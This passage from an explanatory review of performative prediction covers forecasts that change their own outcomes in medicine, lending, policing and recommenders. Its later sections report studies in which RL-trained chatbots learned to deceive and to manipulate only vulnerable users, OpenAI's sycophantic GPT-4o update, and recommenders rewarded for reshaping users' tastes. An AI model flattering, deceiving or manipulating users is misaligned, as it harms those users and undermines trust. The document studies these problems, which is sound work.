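where π₀(x) and π_f(x) are 1 if doctors treat the group under the old and new policies respectively, and 0 if they don't. The product is zero only if one of the factors is. The researchers conclude that a model that stays calibrated in this sense is useless for treatment decisions.

A loss of calibration shows that outcomes have changed, but not whether they have improved. Retraining removes even this warning. A retrained model forecasts 25% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, the centre continues to withhold their radiotherapy, and 25% of them survive. This second model is calibrated both on its development data and on the data that follow its deployment. As the theorem implies, it changes no one's treatment, so the harm from the first model continues. To detect that harm, the centre would have to compare its current results with those from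 before the first model. The bank has the same problem, because its 20% forecast matches its recent records but not the 10% default rate it started from.

The result is also less general than "useless" suggests. With many features, a model may give the same forecast to patients who respond to treatment very differently. If withdrawing the treatment helps half of them and hurts the other half equally, the average outcome and the calibration stay the same.

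*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which retraining makes things worse. A hospital offers ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. For patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, the model predicts 9%. Doctors therefore withhold ECMO and the patients die. When the developers retrain the model on these cases, its forecast for such patients falls to 0%. ECMO may improve enough to save some of them, but the hospital won't find out, because it doesn't offer them the treatment.

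Some of these patients might have died even on ECMO. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes "transformative" prophecies, which change the outcome to match the prediction, from "operative" ones, which change only how the predicted outcome comes about. A prophecy is operative if the patient dies because doctors withdrew treatment but would have died anyway. The hospital records a correct forecast and a death in both cases, so it can't tell which forecasts caused avoidable deaths.

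*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions may have influenced. Developers could also look for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prognosis. These patients' records are valuable but probably overstate how well others with the same prognosis would do if treated, because doctors are more likely to make exceptions for patients who look strong enough to benefit. If a hospital strictly follows a rule against treating patients with a poor prognosis, it will have no such records.

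### Warnings that look wrong because they worked

A useful model can fail tests that a harmful one passes. Balcarcel and colleagues consider a model that predicts whether a patient with sepsis will develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. When the model predicts a high risk, staff give fluids and hydrocortisone, which may keep the blood pressure from dropping. A reviewer who later compares the forecasts with outcomes will conclude that the model exaggerates the risk.

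Suppose that half of the patients on a ward have a 40% risk of sepsis and the rest have a 10% risk, and that warnings lead to treatment that halves the risk in the first group. Cases fall from 250 to 150 per 1,000 patients. The AUC also falls, from 0.70 to 0.60, because the two groups' outcomes are now more alike. A hospital that chose between models by AUC would keep the cancer model that leads to more deaths and discard the sepsis model that prevents 100 cases per 1,000 patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call the sepsis model's situation "beneficial self-defeating".

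Retraining brings the sepsis forecast closer to the observed rate, but this can make it less useful. Suppose that staff respond more strongly to higher forecasts, so that the actual risk in the first group is 0.40 − 0.5 × forecast. Without forecasts, the risk is 40%. A forecast of 40% lowers it to 20%. A developer who retrains on these outcomes will forecast 20%, staff will respond less strongly, and the risk will rise to 30%. Further rounds of retraining produce forecasts of 30%, 25% and 27.5%, approaching a stable forecast of 26.7%. The stable forecast is accurate, but the original one, which was wrong by 20 percentage points, prevented more cases.

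Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, analyse this kind of retraining in general. In their flu example, a high predicted risk leads to widespread vaccination, the disease becomes rare, and retraining on the new data makes vaccination seem unnecessary. Their mathematical model assumes that a higher score leads to a stronger intervention, which lowers the risk. Each type of patient then has exactly one score that correctly predicts the risk after staff have acted on it. As with the travel-time forecasts, successive scores land alternately above and below this value. They settle there if the response is mild, but end up alternating between two values if the response is too steep.

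Even when the scores settle, acting on them isn't generally the best way to use a limited budget for interventions. Liley and colleagues also show that a better method of fitting the model can appear to perform worse than its predecessor, because staff have already acted on the predecessor's scores. An organisation might then reject a real improvement. Their analysis assumes that each round has a new group of patients and that developers see patients' features only before any intervention. If developers also recorded the interventions, they could estimate what the risk would have been without them.

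A simpler remedy is a hold-out set, a random group of patients for whom the hospital computes no score. Their outcomes show the risk without the model, and comparing them with other patients shows whether the model helps. But these patients don't benefit from the warnings. On the ward where a warning halves a 40% risk, there would be about 20 cases that staff could have prevented for every 100 high-risk patients in the hold-out set.

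Both van Amsterdam and colleagues and Balcarcel and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomised trial, in which some hospitals or teams use the model and others don't. This measures patients' outcomes without asking one doctor to treat similar patients differently. But such a trial can take years, and the patients and treatments may have changed by the end. Balcarcel and colleagues also suggest recording how often staff follow the model's recommendations. If staff follow them closely and the model seems to become less accurate, the treatment may be working.

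Scotland's health service has faced this problem on a national scale. Its SPARRA score predicts whether a person will need an emergency hospital admission within the next year. The health service deployed version 3 in 2012–13, calculated scores monthly for almost the whole population, and let family doctors look them up. Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024), in *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, trained version 4 on the records of about 4.8 million residents from 2013 to 2018, when doctors could already act on version 3. If doctors gave extra care to patients with a certain risk factor, that factor may look less dangerous in the records than it is. If version 4 simply replaced version 3, those patients could receive lower scores and lose the care that was protecting them.

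The update had a good reason: the 50,000 people with the highest version 4 scores included about 4,000 more who were later admitted than the top 50,000 under version 3. As a compromise, Liley and colleagues suggest showing doctors the higher of the two scores, which makes the predictions slightly less accurate. This protects patients whom version 3 correctly identified, but it also keeps any overestimates version 3 made. The researchers describe the danger as a possibility and didn't measure how much version 3 had affected the records.

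### Forecasts with several self-consistent values

The loan and sepsis forecasts each have only one value that comes true. Simon's argument guarantees at least one such value for a continuous response, but there may be more. Suppose that a newspaper forecasts the share f of a bank's depositors who will withdraw their savings, and that the actual share is

R(f) = 3f² − 2f³

If few people are expected to withdraw, even fewer do, because most depositors feel safe. If most are expected to withdraw, the others rush to withdraw too. A published forecast f comes true when R(f) = f, which happens at 0 (no withdrawals), 0.5 (half the depositors withdraw) and 1 (a full bank run).

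The next table shows what happens if the newspaper starts from a forecast of 0.45 or 0.55 and always announces the last observed share.

| Round | Starting from 0.45 | Starting from 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.425 | 0.575 |
| 2 | 0.389 | 0.611 |
| 3 | 0.336 | 0.664 |
| 4 | 0.263 | 0.737 |
| 5 | 0.171 | 0.829 |
| 6 | 0.077 | 0.923 |
| 7 | 0.017 | 0.983 |

The slope of R is 6f(1 − f), which is 1.5 at f = 0.5 and 0 at f = 0 and f = 1. Near 0.5, each round increases the distance from 0.5 by about half, while near 0 or 1 errors quickly disappear. Since the influence ratio reaches 1.5, the convergence theorem doesn't apply, so it can't rule out several stable forecasts. A starting difference of ten percentage points, which could come from a small survey, decides whether the bank survives.

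Once the forecasts settle, they are always correct, whether the newspaper predicts calm or a run. The loss function doesn't distinguish between the two outcomes either. If the newspaper scores each depositor's decision with the squared loss, the performative risk is 0.25 at a forecast of 0.5 and 0 at forecasts of 0 and 1. The forecasts of 0 and 1 are both performatively optimal because a quiet week and a bank failure are equally easy to predict.

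Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, raised this problem for oracles, hypothetical AI systems that only answer questions. In *Self-confirming predictions can be arbitrarily bad* (2019), he imagines a donor who has written a charity a cheque for £1 million. Before handing it over, the donor asks the charity to predict the amount, then replaces the cheque with one for a pound less than the prediction. The only prediction that can come true is zero, which leaves the charity with nothing. If the donor instead paid a pound more than the prediction, up to a maximum of £2 million, the only correct prediction would be £2 million. Both predictions are accurate, so accuracy doesn't explain why one result is good and the other bad.

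The donor example is artificial, but the argument applies whenever the outcome depends on the forecast. Whether a self-confirming forecast is good for anyone depends on the response R, which is not part of the scoring rule. Armstrong's "arbitrarily bad" describes how bad such a forecast could be, not how likely a bad one is. When the response is weak, the only self-confirming forecast is close to the outcome that would have occurred anyway. In the loan example, halving b to 0.25 lowers the stable default rate from 20% to 13.3%.

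In Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), the staff of a fictional company argue about whether their prediction machine, which the public can consult, might manipulate people. One argument is that it won't, because training only makes it fit the data. The reply is that training changes the machine when a forecast falsifies itself, but a forecast that fulfils itself leaves no error to correct. Training could therefore leave the machine making self-fulfilling forecasts without any intention to produce them. The story also compares the machine to a prediction market, in which a trader who has bet on an event can profit by making it happen.

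The depositor example supports the reply, though the story is not evidence about any real system. Retraining from 0.55 leads to a forecast of a full run, even though each round only fits the latest data. The market comparison describes deliberate steering, which ordinary retraining doesn't involve. A developer who minimised the performative risk could end up forecasting a run whatever the starting forecast.

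### Scoring only forecasts that nobody has read

Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a way to remove the reward for self-fulfilling forecasts in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017). Their "counterfactual oracle" produces an answer, which a random device then hides in a small share of cases. The developers later score the oracle by comparing these hidden answers with what happened. In all other cases people read the answer, but it doesn't affect the score. The oracle therefore can't improve its score by manipulating readers, only by predicting what will happen when nobody reads its answer.

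The hold-out set that Liley and colleagues propose for hospitals follows the same principle. In the loan example, both methods would give a forecast of 10%, the default rate without any forecasts, instead of 20%. This would be a more useful estimate of the borrowers' risk but a poor prediction of what happens after publication. If the bank set its interest rates by a forecast of 10%, then 15% of its borrowers would default, and the bank would have to allow for the extra losses separately.

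Removing the reward for manipulation also doesn't remove the effect of the forecast. Suppose 60% of a bank's depositors would withdraw if there were no forecast. Publishing an honest forecast of 60% would raise the share to 65%, and further forecasts based on the new figure would lead to a full run. If only 5% would have withdrawn, publishing that number would lower the share to less than 1%, so the forecast would again be wrong, but this time harmless.

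The method also needs enough hidden forecasts. To estimate a default rate of 10% with a standard error of one percentage point, the bank needs about 900 borrowers whose forecasts were hidden. If it hides one forecast in 100, it needs 90,000 borrowers in total. The problem is more serious for forecasts of a bank run, because each hidden forecast yields only one observation, and seeing a forecast of a run might have given the bank time to prepare. The forecasts must also stay hidden. If rumours reach depositors, or another forecaster publishes a similar number, the hidden cases no longer show what would have happened without a forecast.

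### Loans that the bank refused

The methods discussed so far check a forecast against an outcome, but a lender has no outcomes for the applicants it rejected. Suppose a bank lends only to groups of applicants with a forecast default rate below 20%, and its early forecasts come from small samples. It forecasts 15% for a group whose true default rate is 25%, and 25% for another group whose true rate is 15%.

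The bank lends to the first group, sees more defaults than it expected, and corrects the forecast. It refuses the second group, so it collects no further records on that group, and the mistaken forecast of 25% stays however often the bank retrains. New data thus correct forecasts that are too optimistic but not those that are too pessimistic. The bank finds no error when it checks its accuracy on the loans it has made, because none went to the second group. The hospital that stopped offering ECMO to transplant patients has the same problem, since it no longer sees how any of these patients do with the treatment.

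The bank could lend to a random selection of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. If it accepts one in 50, it should count each of these records 50 times when it retrains, so that they represent everyone it would have refused. The resulting estimate is correct on average, but noisy. After 10,000 applications from the second group, the bank would have made 200 such loans, and its estimate of the default rate would have a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. That would usually be enough to discover that the true rate is below 20%. If the forecast had been right, the bank would have incurred about 50 defaults to get this estimate.

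### Streets that the police did not patrol

The police find some crimes only because officers are present. If they send more patrols to an area where they have found more crime, their records for that area will grow faster, whatever happens elsewhere. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), Danielle Ensign, Sorelle Friedler and colleagues represented this process with an urn model.

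The urn contains balls of two colours, one for area A and one for area B. The starting numbers represent the crimes on record. To assign a patrol, the police draw a ball at random, put it back, and go to the area it represents. A patrol discovers a crime with probability λ_A in area A and λ_B in area B, and if it does, the police add another ball of that area's colour. They learn nothing about the area they did not visit. The model assumes that patrols don't deter anyone, so the crime rates stay fixed.

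If the two rates are equal, this is Pólya's urn, a standard model in probability theory. The expected share of patrols in each area stays at its starting value. If the records begin with 90 crimes in area B and 10 in area A because the police used to patrol B more, B will still receive 90% of patrols on average. In any single run, the share settles at a random value. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run division of patrols is equally likely, from almost all in A to almost all in B.

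If the rates differ, the share of patrols sent to the area with more crime approaches 100%. Let p be the current share of A balls. On average, each patrol adds pλ_A balls for A and (1 − p)λ_B balls for B. The number of A balls therefore grows by a fraction proportional to λ_A, and the number of B balls by a fraction proportional to λ_B. Even a small difference eventually makes one colour dominate. Ignoring random fluctuations, the two numbers satisfy

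N_B/N_B(0) = (N_A/N_A(0))^(λ_B/λ_A)

where N_A(0) and N_B(0) are the starting numbers.

In an example with λ_A = 0.6 and λ_B = 0.4, the urn starts with ten balls of each colour. Sending patrols in proportion to crime would give area B 40% of them. After about 19,000 patrols, however, the urn holds 10,000 A balls and only about 1,000 B balls, so B receives about 9% of patrols. A runaway process can therefore take many patrols to approach its end state. The effect of an unfair starting record can also last a long time. If the urn starts with 10 balls for A and 90 for B, the police need about 30,000 patrols before they visit the two areas equally often, although A has more crime throughout.

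Ensign and colleagues tested the model on drug crime data from Oakland, California, that Kristian Lum and William Isaac had assembled for *To predict and serve?* (2016). The data combined police records of drug arrests with estimates, based on a national survey, of where drug users lived. Drug use appeared to be spread fairly widely across the city, but arrests were concentrated in a few neighbourhoods. When Ensign and colleagues used the arrests as the starting record and the estimates as the true crime rates, the simulated patrols concentrated on neighbourhoods with many past arrests far more than the differences in drug use justified. They found similar behaviour in a version of PredPol, a commercial program for predicting crime locations whose developers had published its algorithm.

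The Oakland test combines real arrest records with simulated patrols. It shows that the published algorithm can produce the loop when its users feed it discovered crimes, but not that Oakland's police used it to create one. The result also depends on the survey-based estimates of drug use, since nobody knows the true distribution.

Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that leaves the prediction program unchanged. When a patrol finds a crime, the police draw a second ball and add a ball for that area only if the second ball has the other area's colour. If p is the share of A balls, a discovery in A adds a ball with probability 1 − p, and one in B with probability p. On average, each patrol adds p(1 − p)λ_A balls for A and p(1 − p)λ_B for B, a ratio of λ_A to λ_B regardless of how often the police visit each area. With rates of 0.6 and 0.4, the share of A balls approaches 60%. Starting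 from 10 A balls and 90 B balls, the police would visit the areas equally often after about 1,800 patrols instead of 30,000.

Like the weighting of randomly approved loans, the correction gives more weight to records the deployer was unlikely to obtain. It works only if every area always has some chance of a visit. If the police send all patrols to the top-ranked areas, they get no records from the others, and weighting can't replace the missing records. The correction is also designed to divide patrols in proportion to crime, which isn't necessarily the fairest or most effective division.

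Crime reports from residents could also weaken the loop, because they reach the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. Ensign and colleagues show that adding these reports reduces the runaway effect but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose that for every patrol, residents report an average of 0.3 crimes in area A and 0.2 in area B, half of what a patrol would find in each. Without the correction, the share of patrols in A then settles at about 69%, closer to the proportional 60% than to 100%.

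PredPol's defenders replied that the program relied on crimes reported by victims and did not use drug arrests. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Jeffrey Brantingham, Matthew Valasik and George Mohler, 2018) reports a randomised trial in Los Angeles. Police patrolled locations chosen by the algorithm on some days and by human analysts on others. The racial and ethnic composition of arrests didn't differ significantly between the two. Brantingham and Mohler had helped to found PredPol. The trial is good evidence that switching from analysts to the algorithm did not quickly change who was arrested, but it wasn't designed to detect a loop that builds up over years of retraining. The analysts also relied on police records, so both methods could share the same bias.

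Victims' reports can mislead a model even without any feedback from patrols. Nil-Jana Akpinar, Maria De-Arteaga and Alexandra Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, simulated crime in Bogotá using survey data on how often residents of each district were victims and how often they told the police. A model trained on the reported crimes missed some areas with high crime and low reporting, and sent patrols to areas with less crime but more reporting. If half of victims report crimes in one district and a quarter in another with the same amount of crime, the first will appear to have twice as much. Reweighting by the chance of a patrol doesn't correct this, because these crimes enter the data only when victims contact the police.

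## Systems trained on the reactions of people they influence

In the urn model of policing, patrols distort the crime records but don't change the crime rates. A video platform or chatbot may also change the people whose reactions it learns from, usually gradually. The basic distribution map omits this gradual change because it describes people only after they have finished adjusting.

### When people respond gradually

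Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replaced the distribution map with a transition map, Tr. If d_{t−1} is the last round's distribution and θ_t is the model now in use, the new distribution is

d_t = Tr(d_{t−1}; θ_t)

The same model can therefore produce different data at different dates, depending on what came before it.

Suppose a video platform forecasts how many minutes of sport its viewers watch per day, and displays sport more prominently when the forecast is high. Under a constant forecast, viewing would eventually settle at 10 + 0.5 × forecast. But habits change slowly, so viewers close only a fifth of the gap each week:

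new viewing = 0.8 × old viewing + 0.2 × (10 + 0.5 × forecast)

Viewing starts at 10 minutes. The platform retrains every week, so its forecast is the previous week's viewing. The last column shows what viewing would be if viewers adjusted immediately.

| Week | Forecast | Viewing | Forecast error | Viewing if people adjusted at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 1 | 15 |
| 2 | 11 | 11.9 | 0.9 | 17.5 |
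| 3 | 11.9 | 12.7 | 0.8 | 18.75 |
| 10 | 16.1 | 16.5 | 0.4 | 19.99 |
| 20 | 18.6 | 18.8 | 0.1 | 20 |

Viewing approaches 20 minutes in both versions, but the developer gets much less warning in the slow one, because the forecast is never wrong by more than a minute even as viewing doubles. A short experiment would also mislead the developer. If the platform raised its forecast by 10 minutes for one week, viewing would rise by only 1 minute, which suggests a feedback coefficient of 0.1 rather than the long-run value of 0.5.

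Brown and colleagues limit the reaction with a single constant, which they write as ε and which is written κ here to keep it apart from the sensitivity of the distribution map:

W₁(Tr(d; θ), Tr(d′; θ′)) ≤ κW₁(d, d′) + κ‖θ − θ′‖₂

They prove that retraining converges if

κ(1 + β/γ) < 1

where β and γ are again the smoothness and strong convexity of the loss. The limit is a stable pair, meaning a model and a distribution such that the model is the best fit to the distribution and the distribution stays the same while the model is in use.

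This condition comes from applying the basic convergence theorem to the long-run reaction. If the model changes by one unit and then stays fixed, the data move by at most κ in the first round, a further κ² in the second, and so on. The total is at most κ/(1 − κ), which is the sensitivity ε of the distribution the data eventually settle into. Requiring εβ/γ to be below 1 gives the condition above. The earlier bound on the distance between stable and optimal models also holds with κ/(1 − κ) in place of ε.

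Memory can therefore destabilise retraining that would otherwise converge. In an example by Brown and colleagues, every outcome equals 1 + κ × last outcome + κ × forecast, and the loss is squared, so β = γ. If κ is 0.6, retraining would settle at 2.5 without the last-outcome term. With it, outcomes that start at 1 rise to 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37, and each change is 20% larger than the one before. The long-run reaction to a forecast is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, which is too strong for retraining to converge.

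In other cases the condition is stricter than necessary, because a single constant has to cover both habit and influence. On the video platform, κ must be at least 0.8, the weight on old viewing, so the theorem doesn't guarantee convergence, although retraining does converge. Slow habits can even help retraining converge. On the second travel-time route, where ordinary retraining overshoots further each time, suppose travel times move only a fifth of the way toward 40 − 1.2 × forecast each round. Each round of retraining then reduces the distance from the stable forecast by 44%.

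A developer could also wait for people to settle before retraining. If the video platform retrained only every 11 weeks, viewing would reach 18.4 minutes after 33 weeks and two retrainings. Weekly retraining would bring it to 19.7 minutes in the same time but take 32 retrainings. Brown and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they divided the simulated bank's applicants into three groups, one reacting to the current model, one to the previous model and one to the model before that. Retraining every round always converged sooner, but waiting three rounds took fewer retrainings unless the applicants reacted very strongly.

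In the meantime, the fastest group fared better in one simulation, receiving about 2% more favourable predictions than the slowest over the first ten rounds under either schedule. In an earlier version of the paper, Brown and colleagues also simulated a gradually decaying response, in which each round's data mixed 70% of the reaction to the current model with 30% of the previous round's data. When applicants reacted strongly, the bank's models cycled instead of settling.

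### Partial influence and long histories

Some of the data may not respond to the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* treats each round's data as a mixture of data that follows the distribution map and data from an outside source that may drift over time. Retraining requires (1 − q)ρ to be below 1, where q is the smallest outside share in any round and ρ is the influence ratio. If ρ were 1.2 and roadworks fixed the travel time on the second route at 18 minutes on 40% of days, (1 − q)ρ would be 0.72, and retraining would converge.

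When an outside source keeps changing, the model lags behind because each retraining fits data from the previous round. With an effective ratio of 0.72, if the stable forecast moves by one minute per round, the deployed forecast can in theory lag behind it by up to 1/(1 − 0.72), or about 3.6 minutes.

Farina and Perdomo extend their no-regret result to data that can depend in any way on the whole history of deployed models. The guarantee still compares models only on the data that appeared. On the video platform, a forecast of 20 minutes is accurate if viewers watch 20 minutes, whether or not the platform created the habit.

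### Learners rewarded over time

Brown and colleagues define the optimum as the single model with the lowest loss once people's behaviour has settled. A system that can vary its own behaviour might do better by first changing people and then benefiting from the change. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that the setting with memory is a Markov decision process, the standard model behind reinforcement learning, in which a learner picks actions to maximise total reward over many steps.

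Suppose a viewer rates documentaries 6 out of 10 and angry political videos 2. After three angry videos in a row his tastes change, and from then on he rates angry videos 9 and documentaries 3. A recommender that picks each video for its immediate rating will show him documentaries. One that maximises the total rating over 20 videos will show him only angry videos, because they total 3 × 2 + 17 × 9 = 159, compared with 20 × 6 = 120 for documentaries. Changing his tastes gives a higher total whenever the recommender plans for eight or more videos.

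*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this for a person who can switch from one set of preferences to a second but can't switch back. If the changed person would give a higher long-run average reward than the unchanged one ever could, influencing the person is optimal for any sufficiently long horizon (the number of steps over which the system adds up its reward).

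Shortening a recommender's horizon doesn't remove its incentive to influence users in ways that increase clicks immediately. Clickbait, for example, gets more clicks today but makes users distrust later recommendations. A recommender that looks only one step ahead will choose it, while one with a longer horizon would count the lost clicks. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a longer horizon also rewards influence that increases clicks only later, so no choice of horizon is safe in general.

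### Short-sighted learners that stop being short-sighted

Making a learner ignore the future is also harder than it seems. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) say that an incentive is present if some behaviour would improve the learner's performance. They call it hidden if the learner would never act on it under a particular training method, however long it trained. Changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive, leading the learner to act on it.

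In the first of two small tests, a learner predicts two random numbers that each average 0, so the honest forecast for both is 0. But if it forecasts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly 0 in the next round. Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. Honest forecasts then have an average squared error of 2 per round. A learner that keeps forecasting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the error on the second number and removes the error of 1 on the first, for a total of about 1.25. Gradient descent doesn't lead the learner to this strategy, because it corrects each forecast using only the current error.

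Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. A learner that happens to forecast above 0.5 has a lower loss at the next comparison, so the method keeps and copies it. Learners in large populations often failed the test, while those trained with ordinary gradient descent passed it.

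The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting gains half a point now but loses a full point in the next round. The researchers told the learner to maximise only its current reward, so it should always defect, even though constant defection earns −0.5 per round and constant cooperation earns 0. The plain algorithm passed again, but population-based training often led to cooperation.

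Part of the explanation is that learners are compared over a longer period than each learner's own training signal covers. But some learners cooperated even when they were compared after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also favors cooperation because a learner inclined to cooperate now probably cooperated in the last round too, and so starts from a better position. They found the same effect without a population of learners. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, although they had set it to value only the immediate reward.

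These tests are deliberately small, but ordinary product development can include a similar outer loop. A company may train a recommender on immediate clicks, try several versions, and keep whichever has the highest engagement after a month. This rewards versions that changed their users over the month, even if none was trained to do so.

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner sacrifices performance now, the next learner in that copy gets the benefit, so the first gains no advantage over its competitors. In both tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of plain training, with some exceptions in small populations whose learners were compared very often.

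It didn't work well in the third experiment, a simulated news recommender. The simulated users become more interested in whatever topic the recommender puts at the top, and they use the service more or less often depending on how much they like it. Population-based training reached high accuracy faster, but the users' interests and the mix of users also shifted faster, and interests shifted further overall. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user remained. The extra shift appeared only in recommenders with an accuracy above 60%. Below that, population-based training caused less shift than plain training, so a test on a weak recommender could miss the problem.

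The simulation shows that two recommenders with the same stated objective can affect the same readers differently because of how their developers trained and selected them. The researchers built the readers' reactions into the simulation, so it can't show whether real readers react the same way.

### Do recommenders change what people want?

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to predict how a recommender would change users' preferences before it was deployed. They trained a neural network on simulated users' past choices to estimate how preferences develop, then used it to simulate the same users under a new recommender. The network's estimates were almost as good as those of a method that was given the true rules of the simulation.

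A recommender trained by reinforcement learning drove the simulated users' preferences towards a single point. A short-sighted recommender did the same, but less strongly. With random recommendations, preferences stayed more varied and drifted in the opposite direction. Carroll and colleagues treat this drift under random recommendations as "natural", using it to approximate what would happen without a recommender.

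They measure unwanted change by comparing how much the user now values each item he chooses with how much he would have valued it had his preferences developed naturally. Suppose the viewer from the earlier example would have kept rating angry videos 2 if left alone. Each angry video that he now rates 9 then adds 7 to the measure, whereas an ordinary engagement score would record the 9 as a success. By their overall evaluation, the recommender trained by reinforcement learning scored 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which scored 40% worse than a recommender that they had penalised for such shifts.

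The method requires assumptions about how people choose, because no platform observes preferences directly. It also flags any departure from the natural path, even one the user would welcome. In 2022 the researchers noted that nobody had measured how much manipulative influence recommenders have in practice. Two large experiments on real people have since produced differing results.

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants. The researchers built a YouTube-like site with real YouTube videos and altered YouTube's own recommendations so that some participants saw a politically balanced selection and others a slanted one. The slanted recommendations had little effect on policy opinions. The researchers found no consistent sign of polarisation, although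 they acknowledge that academic experiments of this size can miss small effects.

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) report an experiment in which 1,256 users of the social network X let a browser extension rearrange their feeds for ten days during the 2024 American presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, and the extension showed participants more or fewer of them. This changed their feelings towards the other party by just over 2 points on a 100-point scale.

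The two results are compatible. Liu and colleagues varied the political slant of videos and measured opinions on policy, while Piccardi and colleagues varied hostile content and measured hostility. Two points in ten days is a small change for one person, but it came from only reordering posts already in circulation. Neither experiment tested the feedback loop, in which a platform retrains on the reactions of users it has changed, then changes them further. The simulations include that loop, but their users are not real people. On the evidence so far, a change in ranking can shift some attitudes slightly within days. Nobody has shown whether such shifts fade or add up over years, as viewing does in the sports example.

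### Chatbots trained on approval

Developers usually train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the chatbot learns to produce answers with a high predicted reward. People judge an answer after reading it, so it can earn their approval by being good or by influencing their judgment. Carroll and colleagues argue in a 2024 paper that without special precautions, this training may teach a chatbot to win people over by flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving out inconvenient information.

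Some developers also train on ratings from ordinary users. Williams and Carroll (2024, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*) trained language models with reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users, in settings that resembled practical uses of chatbots. The models reliably learned extreme forms of manipulation and deception. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

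Average ratings would hardly reveal a chatbot that manipulates only vulnerable users. Suppose that 2% of users are vulnerable, that honest answers get a thumbs-up from 60% of all users, and that manipulative answers get one from 90% of vulnerable users but only 20% of the others. A chatbot that manipulated everyone would have an approval rate of 21.4%, so training would quickly discourage it. One that manipulated only the vulnerable users would reach 60.6%, slightly more than the honest chatbot. Training on a very large number of conversations can reinforce this small advantage, but a reviewer who read 100 random conversations would come across about two manipulative ones. Williams and Carroll also tried continued safety training, and using another language model to filter out problematic answers during training. These measures helped in some settings and backfired in others, where subtler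 manipulation appeared.

Because the researchers made the simulated users vulnerable, the experiment doesn't show how many real users are vulnerable. It is still good evidence that training on approval can find and exploit vulnerable users.

A milder form of the problem appeared in ChatGPT in 2025. On 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made the chatbot flatter users and endorse their doubtful ideas. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user.

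Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but none of the tests that decided a release specifically measured sycophancy. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This resembles the clickbait case, where the immediate reaction is favourable and the harm comes later.

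OpenAI's account doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, because the update combined several changes. It also doesn't show that the chatbot changed anyone's preferences. If users already liked flattery, the system learned an existing preference rather than changing it. The episode is clear evidence that user approval can be a poor measure of what a developer wants, but weaker evidence of a feedback loop in which users come to want more flattery.

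More recent work finds the same tendency across models. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes a comparison of 11 models, which protected the user's self-image more than human respondents did, by an average of 45 percentage points. In 48% of cases the models affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took, so they would have told both parties that they were right. The comparison also found that preference datasets, the human judgements developers use to train reward models, reward this behaviour. If so, collecting more such judgements would reinforce it.

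Human approval may not be the only cause of sycophancy. The 2026 paper also cites a study that found sycophancy in models before any RLHF, though a later check on OpenAI's base models did not reproduce this. A model may learn to agree with people from the text it first trains on, and training on approval may then strengthen that tendency. The form of the feedback also matters, since models accept an objection more readily when it arrives as the next message in a conversation than when they have to compare it side by side with the original answer.

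### Which changes are manipulation?

Teachers and therapists also change what people want, and people often thank them for it. A rule against all influence would forbid educational software, but accepting any change people later approve of would permit manipulation that wins their approval. Carroll and colleagues let a person's reward function depend on a cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and moods. The system's actions can alter this state, so its designer has to choose which state's reward function to use when evaluating the system. If different states favour different behaviour, the mathematics alone doesn't determine which behaviour is best.

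They compare eight criteria. The objections in the table are theirs.

| Criterion | Whose judgement counts | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores all earlier objections to the influence |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock people into views they would have outgrown |
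| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on improving on that path, and can still reward influence |
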